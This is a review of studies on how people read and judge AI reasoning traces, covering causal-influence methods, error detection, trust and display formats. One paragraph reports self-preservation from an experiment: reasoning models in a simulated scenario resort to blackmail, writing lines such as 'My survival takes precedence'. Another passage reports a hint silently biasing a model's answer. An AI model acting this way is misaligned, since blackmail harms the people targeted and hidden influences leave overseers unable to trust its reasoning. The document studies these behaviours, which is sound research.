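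The other two methods use attention, the internal mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. One identifies sentences that receive unusually concentrated attention from later ones. The other blocks attention to one sentence and measures how much the token probabilities change in each later sentence. The average correlations with resampling were only 0.22 for concentrated attention and 0.20 for blocked attention, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues emphasise how well the methods agree, and argue that these correlations are substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods capture partly different aspects of causation. If so, there is no single list of influential steps for a reader to get right, and someone who could perfectly judge what one method measures could do poorly on a test based on another.

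Resampling can also mislead, because a model often repeats an idea later in the trace after researchers have removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. They applied this method to traces in which four reasoning models resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario. Some of these traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would probably take as the motive. These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

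Macar and colleagues also found that influence can be spread across a whole trace. They took 40 traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but was never mentioned. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model increasingly long portions of each trace. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so it would make little sense to ask a reader to pick out a single decisive one.

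### Whether the text reveals influence at all

No one seems to have published a replication of Levy and colleagues' experiment with human readers, but two papers from 2026 are relevant to its explanation.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how the steps in a trace relate to one another as text. They defined 14 kinds of link, including those from a premise to its result, from a plan to the step that carries it out and from a claim to its correction. Four team members labelled 31 traces, two working independently on each. Their agreement on the links was 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also compared links of this kind with causal links, measured with a method from *Thought Anchors*, and found that the causal links did not reflect the structure of the text.

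This result fits the idea that participants in the removal study were identifying one kind of link while the test measured another. It doesn't prove that idea, because the two studies used different traces and causal measures, and annotators who designed the labels will agree more than ordinary readers. But it shows that people can read the structure of a trace consistently, which would be surprising if they couldn't understand the text.

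Du and colleagues asked whether language models can do any better at finding influential steps. They measured a step's "advantage", the change in the model's probability of reaching its original answer after writing the step. In one geometry trace, two steps that suggest there may be an error look almost the same. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

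Only about 2% of steps in the traces of the small model that the researchers mainly studied shifted the probability by more than 0.1. Language models that rated the steps from the text alone were poor at finding them. The best scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Training improved the ratings, but they were much less accurate for traces with correct answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models rated as most influential, 55–60% were influential in traces with wrong answers, but only 8–16% in traces with correct answers. The 55–60% figure may overstate the models' ability, since the influential step in a wrong trace is often the one that announces the answer, which is easy to spot.

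Judges trained on thousands of examples still missed most of the influential steps in correct solutions, so the text may not contain the information needed to identify them. The participants' low scores are therefore less likely to have come from inattention or a lack of expertise. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have no measured influence. If a model can evaluate a logical expression from any point in its working, a necessary step that works out part of the expression has an advantage of zero.

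### Checking the argument instead

A shopper who wants to know whether the jacket costs $50 needs to see what each claim is based on and whether it follows, but she does not need to know what made the model write each sentence. *State over Tokens*, by the same three researchers and Shauli Ravfogel, argues that a trace can sometimes be read this way, as a series of steps that lead logically to the answer, even though it is not a faithful explanation of the computation.

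*State over Tokens* illustrates the first half of that position with a program that generates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five numbers to produce the sixth, but they do not show how it did so. They do, however, allow a reader who knows the rule to check the result. The rule is to multiply the first number by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, and add the products:

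**1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42**

The check works whether the program used this rule, a different formula or a stored list. It would fail for the paper's second program, which adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the numbers back. That program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. Its calculations are just as good, but its working is useless to a reader who takes the numbers at face value. To check an argument, a reader therefore needs the steps to mean what they appear to mean, but does not need to know which step caused the next.

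Long traces make even this kind of checking harder. Lee and colleagues found that most of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces aren't used to derive the final answer, often because the model corrects them within a few sentences. A reader who rejects a trace at the first error will reject many sound arguments, so she has to follow how the steps connect in the text to see whether the answer still depends on the mistake.

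Levy and colleagues' experiment does not show how well people can do this. They did not ask participants whether any step was right or whether the answer followed, and the models had solved all 15 problems correctly, so there was no wrong answer to catch. *State over Tokens* leaves open how far the same text can both carry a model's working and help a reader verify the result.

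## What readers trust when the reasoning contains an error

Park and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning behind moral verdicts and studied how 800 participants responded. The participants usually reported a contradiction but missed most omissions, and their trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning.

### Planting the errors

The scenarios came from MORALISE, a set of images with short descriptions of everyday situations. The behaviour in each scenario is labelled as morally acceptable or not, based on the majority view of annotators. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning about 400 scenarios. Some of these traces reached the labelled verdict, and others were coherent arguments for the opposite one.

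The researchers read all 800 clean traces and regenerated any that skipped a critical step, contradicted themselves or described something that wasn't there. They made flawed versions with small edits:

- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a sentence to deny its original claim, so that it conflicted with an earlier step.
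- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

GPT-4 also gave each trace a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one ("likely", "suggests") or a confident one ("definitely", "it is evident that").

The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each participant saw one scenario with one trace and one verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust on seven-point scales. The trust question was whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review, but the paper's appendix describes it as trust in the response overall. These are different measures, because a person could accept one response without wanting the system to work unsupervised.

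### How well people noticed

Participants reported an error in 15.5% of clean traces, 39.4% of traces with an omission, 69.0% with a contradiction and 66.3% with a hallucination. The table separates verdicts that matched the label ("right") from those that did not ("wrong").

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Clean | 4 | 5.86 | 4.45 |
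| Right | Omission | 31 | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Right | Contradiction | 55 | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Right | Hallucination | 51 | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | Clean | 27 | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Omission | 48 | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Wrong | Hallucination | 78 | 2.07 | 1.43 |

Detection rates alone can mislead, because someone who reported an error in every trace would detect all the real ones. Signal detection theory corrects for this. As *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains, it assumes that people report a signal when their internal impression of it passes a threshold. Here the signal is an error. Flawed traces give a stronger impression of error on average, but the impressions overlap, so people miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

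**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For omissions, z(39.4%) is −0.27 and z(15.5%) is −1.02, which gives a d′ of 0.75. The d′ is 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for hallucinations. If half the traces were flawed, a person with no bias towards either answer would be right about 65% of the time with omissions and 77% with contradictions. These figures describe the whole group because nobody judged enough traces for an individual score.

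Participants reported omissions more often when the verdict was wrong (48%) than when it was right (31%). It would be natural to conclude that people examine reasoning more carefully when they dislike where it leads. But false alarms rose too, from 4% to 27%, and sensitivity fell:

| Error | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 1.88 | 1.53 |
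| Hallucination | 1.78 | 1.39 |

What changed was mainly the threshold. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the usual formula for it:

**c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

A higher c means more reluctance to report an error. For omissions, c fell from 1.12 when the verdict was right to 0.33 when it was wrong. A wrong verdict made people more willing to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. With about 100 people per condition, the drop in sensitivity for omissions is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce, and the other two drops are well within that range.

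The sensitivity figures for wrong verdicts may also be too low. If the label is right, an argument for the opposite verdict probably has a weak premise, even if every step follows from the one before. A participant who reports an error in such a "clean" trace may therefore be right, but the calculation counts the report as a false alarm. Park and colleagues treat the labels as a consensus, not as moral truth, and acknowledge that some participants may have reported an error only because they disagreed with the verdict. This ambiguity would not arise for a question with a definite answer, such as the price of a jacket.

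The question's wording is a particular problem for omissions. A missing step is not obviously "a factual or logical error", so a reader could notice the gap and still answer no. Park and colleagues suggest that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. A shopper who subtracts the coupon herself might think the same of the step missing from the omission trace. The 39.4% may therefore understate how many people noticed the omission.

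### Agreement and trust

Trust in the system correlated with agreement with the verdict at 0.82. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects whether people agree with the verdict, and that people who agree are less likely to examine the reasoning.

The experiment supports the first conclusion well because it randomly assigned the verdict each participant saw. With clean reasoning, changing the verdict from right to wrong lowered average trust by 2.48 points, almost twice the 1.35-point drop from adding a contradiction to the reasoning for a right verdict.

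The 0.82 correlation is inflated, though, because it pools right and wrong verdicts, and a wrong verdict lowered both ratings. The correlation was 0.72 among right verdicts and 0.64 among wrong ones. Some of this remaining correlation could come from people's rating habits, since a person who avoids the ends of a scale will do so on both questions.

The evidence that agreement reduces scrutiny is much weaker. Reporting an error had a correlation of −0.29 with agreement overall, but only −0.15 among people who saw a right verdict and −0.20 among those who saw a wrong one. (The text of the paper's first version gives somewhat stronger figures than its table.) The correlations within these two groups account for no more than 4% of the variance. They also can't show whether people overlook errors because they agree or agree less because they have found an error. Estimated sensitivity was higher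 when the verdict was right, even though those participants agreed far more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agreement made people inattentive.

The reasoning also mattered to participants. Those who reported an error tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.45), and the correlation was nearly as strong within each of the two groups (−0.41 and −0.42). When the verdict was right, a contradiction raised error reports by 51 percentage points and lowered trust by 1.35 points, while a hallucination raised reports by 47 percentage points and lowered trust by 1.43 points. An omission raised reports by only 27 percentage points and lowered trust by 0.73 points. Trust fell roughly in line with how many people noticed a problem. The smaller drop for omissions may have occurred because fewer people noticed them, not because those who noticed didn't care.

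Participants could reasonably agree strongly with a correct verdict even if the reasoning was bad, because they could look at the image and judge for themselves. Flawed reasoning is a better reason to doubt the system's future judgments, which are the subject of the main version of the trust question.

Participants' average trust in even the best traces was only 4.45 out of 7. Some participants may object to any AI making moral judgments without review, however well it reasons. The researchers measured trust with a single question, so they couldn't separate that objection from doubts about the particular trace.

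Park and colleagues also counted the people who missed an error and still gave a high rating (5 or more) for agreement or trust. When the verdict was right, this was 42% of participants for omissions and 11% for contradictions. The contrast fits the other results, but the exact figures need caution. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 42% is 36–48%, which is narrower than the interval of about 33–52% that a group of 100 people would produce.

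### What models and metrics notice

Models can miss omissions, as people do, but defining the errors for them can help. Park and colleagues had a model judge the same traces, using three sets of instructions. When they asked it the same general question as the participants, it reported an error in 31% of traces with an omission, 75% with a contradiction and 82% with a hallucination, but also in 20% of clean traces. When they gave it definitions of the three errors, it found 79% of omissions and nearly all the other errors, without flagging more clean traces.

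They also scored the edited traces with two ROSCOE metrics. Self-consistency depends on the most contradictory pair of steps, and the missing-step score used the clean trace as its reference. The last two columns of the table show how much each edit worsened these scores, in standard deviations.

| Error | People (d′) | Model, general question (d′) | Model, with definitions (d′) | Self-consistency | Missing-step score |
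|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 0.03 | 2.38 |
| Contradiction | 1.51 | 1.52 | 2.90 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Hallucination | 1.44 | 1.76 | 3.17 | not scored | not scored |

Given the same question as people, the model was about as good as they were at recognising contradictions but worse at recognising omissions. The definitions made a large difference, so people might also find more omissions if told what to look for, but the experiment did not test this. When the researchers went further and told the model to check specifically for a missing premise, it found 90% of omissions but flagged half of the clean traces, and its d′ for omissions fell to 1.28.

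Self-consistency hardly changed when a trace omitted steps but clearly worsened when a trace contained contradictions, as its formula implies. The missing-step score responded strongly to omissions, but only because it was calculated by comparison with the clean trace.

A contradiction metric therefore misses the errors that readers miss most often. A product that used one to highlight suspicious steps would mostly flag errors that many readers already notice. Researchers who compared the metric with readers' error reports on these traces could find encouraging agreement, partly because both tend to miss omissions.

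Readers can catch some hallucinations that text-only metrics can't. Park and colleagues did not score hallucinations with ROSCOE because many of the invented details were visual, and the short description neither stated nor contradicted them. If a trace mentions a warning sign that isn't in the picture, a reader can see the mistake, but a program that compares sentences can't detect it when the description doesn't mention signs.

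The shared weakness for omissions matters more if models often leave out steps. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 judged 1,200 unedited traces from six models, and omissions were the typical error of the proprietary ones, at 36–42%. In the revised version, which covers newer models, the figure for omissions is 56–68%. Yet in a smaller check in the same version, the judge found errors of any kind in only 23% of traces from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. These results are hard to reconcile unless the larger figures are shares of errors rather than of traces.

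Even the 23% may be mostly false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of sound traces and catches 79% of flawed ones, a rate of 23% implies that only about 5% of the traces contain an error. The judge still has some value, since annotators who reviewed a sample of its labels for the first version agreed with more than 90% of them. But the evidence that people overlook omissions is much stronger than the evidence that omissions are the most common error in practice.

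### Contradictions in factual explanations

People can rely on their own opinions when they judge moral scenarios. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) instead used factual questions that most people could not answer unaided. The explanations in the study were supporting details that a model gave for an answer, not reasoning that it wrote before answering.

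In a first study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of those 13. Some noticed inconsistencies, such as a response stating that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but also that each had hosted twice. Those who noticed often asked further questions, and one participant reported trusting ChatGPT less because of such inconsistency. Many participants also believed that the explanations showed, at least roughly, how ChatGPT had reached its answers. Those who rejected this idea most strongly all knew a great deal about language models.

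In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
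|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When shown an answer without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Participants rated explanations of correct and wrong answers almost equally on how well they justified the answer (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). Adding sources, by contrast, increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Most of these sources were accurate, and 189 participants never clicked on one, so worse sources might do harm.

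Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Without an explanation, they agreed with about 73% of Theta's wrong answers. The contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people reject the answer.

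This supports Park and colleagues' finding that people respond to visible contradictions, and the measure is closer to reliance because participants had to choose an answer. But the contradictions occurred naturally in responses to only three questions, which may have differed in other ways, such as how plausible the wrong answer was. About seven in ten participants still followed an answer when the text below gave evidence against it. The explanations were all under 180 words, and Kim and colleagues warn that people may not notice contradictions in longer or more technical ones.

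People also accept many wrong answers when they see a reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw traces judged 64.5% of answers correct, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

### Confident wording and length

In the moral scenarios, a confident tone made people less likely to report an error. The rate fell from 38.3% with a neutral tone to 31.2% when the verdict was right, and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it was wrong. Agreement and average trust hardly changed, with trust going from 3.58 to 3.54 for right verdicts and from 1.78 to 1.76 for wrong ones. A hedged tone produced nearly the same results as a neutral one, so the data do not support Park and colleagues' suggestion that hedging leads to better-calibrated judgments.

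They interpret the fall in error reports as a loss of scrutiny, but some of it may be a fall in false alarms, because the rates appear to include clean traces. For right verdicts, the three tones average 35%, which matches the average of all four kinds of trace. Without the clean traces, the average would be 46%. If a confident tone cut detection from 45% to 35% and false alarms from 15% to 10%, for example, sensitivity would stay at about 0.9, and people would only have become more reluctant to report errors. Separate false-alarm rates for each tone would show whether this happened.

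Expressions of certainty had a much clearer effect in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answered questions from an academic test with help from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, while others judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions.

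In one experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose with the model's stated certainty. Several differences between the studies could explain why the trust result in the moral scenarios was different. "I am not sure that the answer is A" is a direct statement about the answer, whereas a scattered "perhaps" is easy to overlook. Participants who saw 40 answers could also compare levels of certainty, while those in the moral study saw one trace. People who can't answer a physics question have little else to base their judgment on, whereas most people have an opinion about whether an action is wrong.

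Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no explanation, and a statistical test found moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

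With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUC was 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC can be converted to the d′ scale:

**d′ = √2 × z(AUC)**

This gives 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The figure for people is lower than the 0.75 for detecting omissions in moral reasoning, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it.

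To see whether better wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's own confidence. With these responses, participants' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the academic questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to give a better one.

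## How the display of reasoning changes readers' judgments

Readers can judge only the reasoning that a product shows them. If the product shows a summary, a metric that scores the full trace scores text they never see. Suppose a model writes the contradiction trace for the jacket, and the product condenses it to "I applied the discount and then the coupon, which gives $50." The full trace would still get a very poor self-consistency score because of the $55, but the shopper would see no contradiction in the summary. If she trusts the answer, researchers learn nothing about how she responds to contradictions.

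### What products show in late 2026

Anthropic has shown developers less of Claude's thinking with each generation. According to Amazon Web Services' documentation, *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the full text. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic omits the summary too unless a developer requests it. Developers decide what their own apps display, so what users see may differ.

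Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 provides summaries instead of full reasoning traces, and that ChatGPT typically puts these summaries in a drop-down that users can open or ignore. Some open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, expose their full traces.

Outside researchers therefore often have only summaries to score, which was also the problem with Santano's results for Gemini.

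### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one problem, participants had to pick which of five sentences most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. They had to consult an AI in a chat window at least once per problem, and could ask it further questions before choosing an answer. The researchers had picked problems so that the AI alone got five of the ten right, but did not tell participants which of its answers were wrong.

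One group of 187 people saw only the AI's answers. Another 189 saw a summary of its reasoning together with each answer. The remaining 183 saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

| | Answers only | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
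| How interesting the AI was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, and summaries made almost no difference. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is more reliable because GPT-5 produced both. Scores were 0.07 of a problem lower with summaries, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 lower to 0.23 higher. Trust, however, was 0.22 points higher with summaries (roughly 0.07 to 0.37). The same model answered the same problems, so the extra trust is unlikely to reflect better answers. It could partly reflect the extra questions about the reasoning that the summary group answered after each problem, which may have drawn their attention to the reasoning.

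### Overconfidence with full traces

All three groups thought they had done much better than they had. The gap was largest with full traces, at 2.44 problems, compared with 1.96 with summaries and 1.74 with answers only. Participants' estimates of their own scores were nearly identical across the groups, so the gap was larger with full traces because that group solved fewer problems.

The researchers suggest that people were overconfident because they enjoyed using an AI that showed its reasoning and took that feeling as a sign that they were doing well. In their statistical model, people who found the AI more interesting to use overestimated their performance more, and trust added little once the model accounted for interest. But interest explains only about a fifth of the extra overestimation with full traces. The researchers also did not experimentally vary how much people enjoyed the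 AI, so people may instead have liked it more because they felt they were doing well.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Fernandes and colleagues scored these ratings with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

**Brier score = Σ (confidence − result)² / number of answers**

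Lower scores are better. A person who is 80% confident every time and gets six out of ten right scores (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10, or 0.28. Someone who leaves the slider at 50% every time scores 0.25. Participants averaged 0.289 when shown answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces, so on average every group did worse than if they had left the slider at 50%.

People were slightly more confident when they were right, but the display had no clear effect on this difference. The AUC for their confidence ratings was 0.56 to 0.59 in the three groups, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged a model's answers instead of their own.

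In one follow-up question, readers rated how well the reasoning matched the AI's final answer, which is close to rating its coherence. Readers of full traces gave an average of 80.6 out of 100 and readers of summaries gave 76.9, yet the readers of full traces solved fewer problems. This does not show that coherence harms readers, because the groups differed in other ways, but a high coherence rating is not enough to show that a trace has helped anyone.

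Participants who said that they thought carefully when working with AI, by planning, monitoring and evaluating their thinking, tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18).

### Why the full-trace group might have done worse

GPT-5's full traces are hidden, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for that group. They chose problems on which both models had the same accuracy, but the models may still differ in how persuasive they are when wrong and how well they answer follow-up questions. The lower scores could come from the length of the traces, the model that wrote them, or both.

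Another difference is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues think should have helped by giving people time to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. If so, the scores, if anything, understate the damage from full traces. But a trace usually builds towards its answer, so many people probably knew what the AI would choose before they pressed the button, and it may not have prompted any independent thought.

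Participants' comments suggest that about 35% of the full-trace group relied on the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. These differences are what one would expect if full traces encourage people to let the AI do the work, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The full-trace group's average score was the closest to the AI's own score of 5, which is also consistent with this explanation.

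About 10% of the full-trace group found the traces burdensomely long, and one person asked the AI to "dumb it down". Yet the groups reported similar workloads, and sessions averaged 51 minutes with full traces and 59 with summaries. People probably skimmed the full traces, since reading every line should have taken longer, and skimming would explain why the full traces did not feel like more work. The models may also have responded at different speeds, which would affect the session times.

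### Summaries that seem more complete than the original

Bhambri and colleagues gave their 100 participants less opportunity to skim, because the whole task was to read and rate the reasoning. The researchers tested the raw DeepSeek R1 traces, which were good for training models but hard to follow, and two more readable versions written by GPT-4o-mini. One was a summary of under 100 words. The other was an explanation of the answer, for which the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that it had answered the question itself.

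Each participant read five questions about how facts in a short passage overlapped in time, along with the model's answers and one kind of reasoning. Twenty-five people saw each kind, and the table shows their ratings on five-point scales.

| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Assembled from the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
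| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but numbers like 3.46 look like averages. Its introduction also gives 125 participants, while the abstract and methods give 100.)

Readers saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the full traces, even though a short summary of a long trace has to leave things out. They probably noticed a gap when they could no longer follow the argument, which happens more easily in a long and rambling text. A missing-step metric that used the full trace as its reference would instead give the trace a perfect score and penalise the summary for whatever it left out. The metric and the readers would disagree even if both were accurate, because the metric measures what the text omits, while readers judge whether it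 reads as a complete argument.

The frustration ratings seem to contradict the similar workloads in the LSAT study, but the different tasks may explain this. Someone solving a problem can skip a tedious trace and look at the answer, while someone rating traces has to read each one.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve the model's performance and producing separate explanations for users. This makes sense if the aim is an explanation that people can follow. They did not ask participants to judge whether answers were right, so their study does not show that separate explanations would help people do this. A tidy explanation could also leave out useful evidence, such as a sentence in the trace that mentions a misleading hint.

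### Which format people prefer, and which helps them find errors

In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people recruited through university classes compared six ways of presenting reasoning. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning in response to different prompts. The simplest format with explicit reasoning was a series of steps, produced by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The other three formats were a direct answer, five separately sampled solutions with a majority vote, and a solution based on a reusable template.

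Of 140 problems, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. They planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some flawed and some not, and either picked the step they thought contained an error or said there was none. On another problem, participants rated how much they would rely on each format. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

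Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with more structure but check reasoning better when it is a plain series of steps. The table shows the results for three formats, with 95% confidence intervals (calculated here by Wilson's method, since the paper gives none).

| | Plain steps | Plan-and-Solve | Least-to-Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it as most helpful | 11 of 50: 22% (13–35%) | 13 of 50: 26% (16–40%) | 11 of 50: 22% (13–35%) |
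| Noticed that a flawed solution had an error | 22 of 24: 92% (74–98%) | 23 of 24: 96% (80–99%) | 24 of 26: 92% (76–98%) |
| Picked the right step, if they picked one | 21 of 22: 95% (78–99%) | 12 of 21: 57% (37–76%) | 19 of 21: 90% (71–97%) |
| False alarms | 2 of 26: 8% (2–24%) | 5 of 26: 19% (9–38%) | 5 of 24: 21% (9–40%) |

The preference for Plan-and-Solve over plain steps was a matter of two votes. Across eight more specific questions, such as which format made the solution easiest to understand, plain steps got the most votes in total (91, compared with 87 for Plan-and-Solve and 83 for Least-to-Most). The study therefore provides little evidence that people prefer either structured format to plain steps.

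The false-alarm rates are also too uncertain to rank the formats. If plain steps and Plan-and-Solve had the same true rate, a gap of at least three false alarms would occur by chance about 42% of the time.

Participants noticed errors about equally often with plain steps and with Plan-and-Solve, but they found the step containing the error much more often with plain steps. The difference remains in a fairer calculation that includes people who missed the error or could not say where it was, with participants finding the step in 21 of 24 flawed solutions with plain steps (88%) and 12 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve (50%).

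One possible reason is that the same mistake can appear in both the plan and a later step. If the plan for the jacket says to take $25 off and a later step calculates $80 − $25 = $55, the error is in the plan, but a reader who understood the problem could reasonably point to the calculation and get the question wrong.

Lim and colleagues planted errors in only six plain-step solutions and six Plan-and-Solve solutions, and about four people judged each one. Two badly placed errors could therefore account for most of the wrong choices in Plan-and-Solve. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they treat every judgment as independent. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could have spotted a wrong number by remembering the right one from another version. A user who sees only one trace can't do that, so the high rates of error detection probably wouldn't carry over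 to ordinary use.

Lim and colleagues' claim that the formats people rated best for checking reasoning also had the most false alarms is only partly true. Least-to-Most got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for plain steps) and for encouraging critical evaluation (16 against 6). But plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect (16 against 9), and people were good at locating errors in Least-to-Most. Their impressions of the formats were therefore closer to their performance than the paper suggests.

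The trust ratings do not show a conflict either. Plain steps had the highest average for reliance, at 4.04 out of 5, followed by Plan-and-Solve at 3.88. Every solution in that part of the study was correct, so readers' willingness to rely on them was justified. The study would have needed to include wrong solutions to test whether a format makes people trust solutions too much.

### Steps that readers can check and correct

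A display can also make checking easier. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) prompted a model to write steps that each state a goal, the premises and a partial result. The interface separates the steps and links each premise to the earlier result it came from. For the jacket, a step with the goal "apply the coupon" would list a sale price of $60 as a premise. A reader who clicked on that premise and found $55 in the earlier step would see the contradiction. She could then correct that step, and the model would rewrite everything after it.

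The design barely changes larger models' accuracy on school mathematics problems, but makes the output about three times as long. Some of the extra length is formatting code that readers never see. The rest comes from repeating information so that each step makes sense by itself.

In the experiment, 37 people used this interface and 43 saw ordinary chain-of-thought answers. Each checked four solutions from Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong. When participants said a solution was wrong, they gave feedback and the model tried again.

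| | Structured steps | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% (13 people) | 60% (24 people) |

Schröppel reports significant improvements in ease of use and usefulness, but no significant difference in trust or in either measure of performance. However, he used two-sided tests for performance and one-sided tests, which can detect only improvements, for the ratings. If the ratings were also given two-sided tests, the difference in ease of use would still be significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the difference in usefulness would not (p ≈ 0.09).

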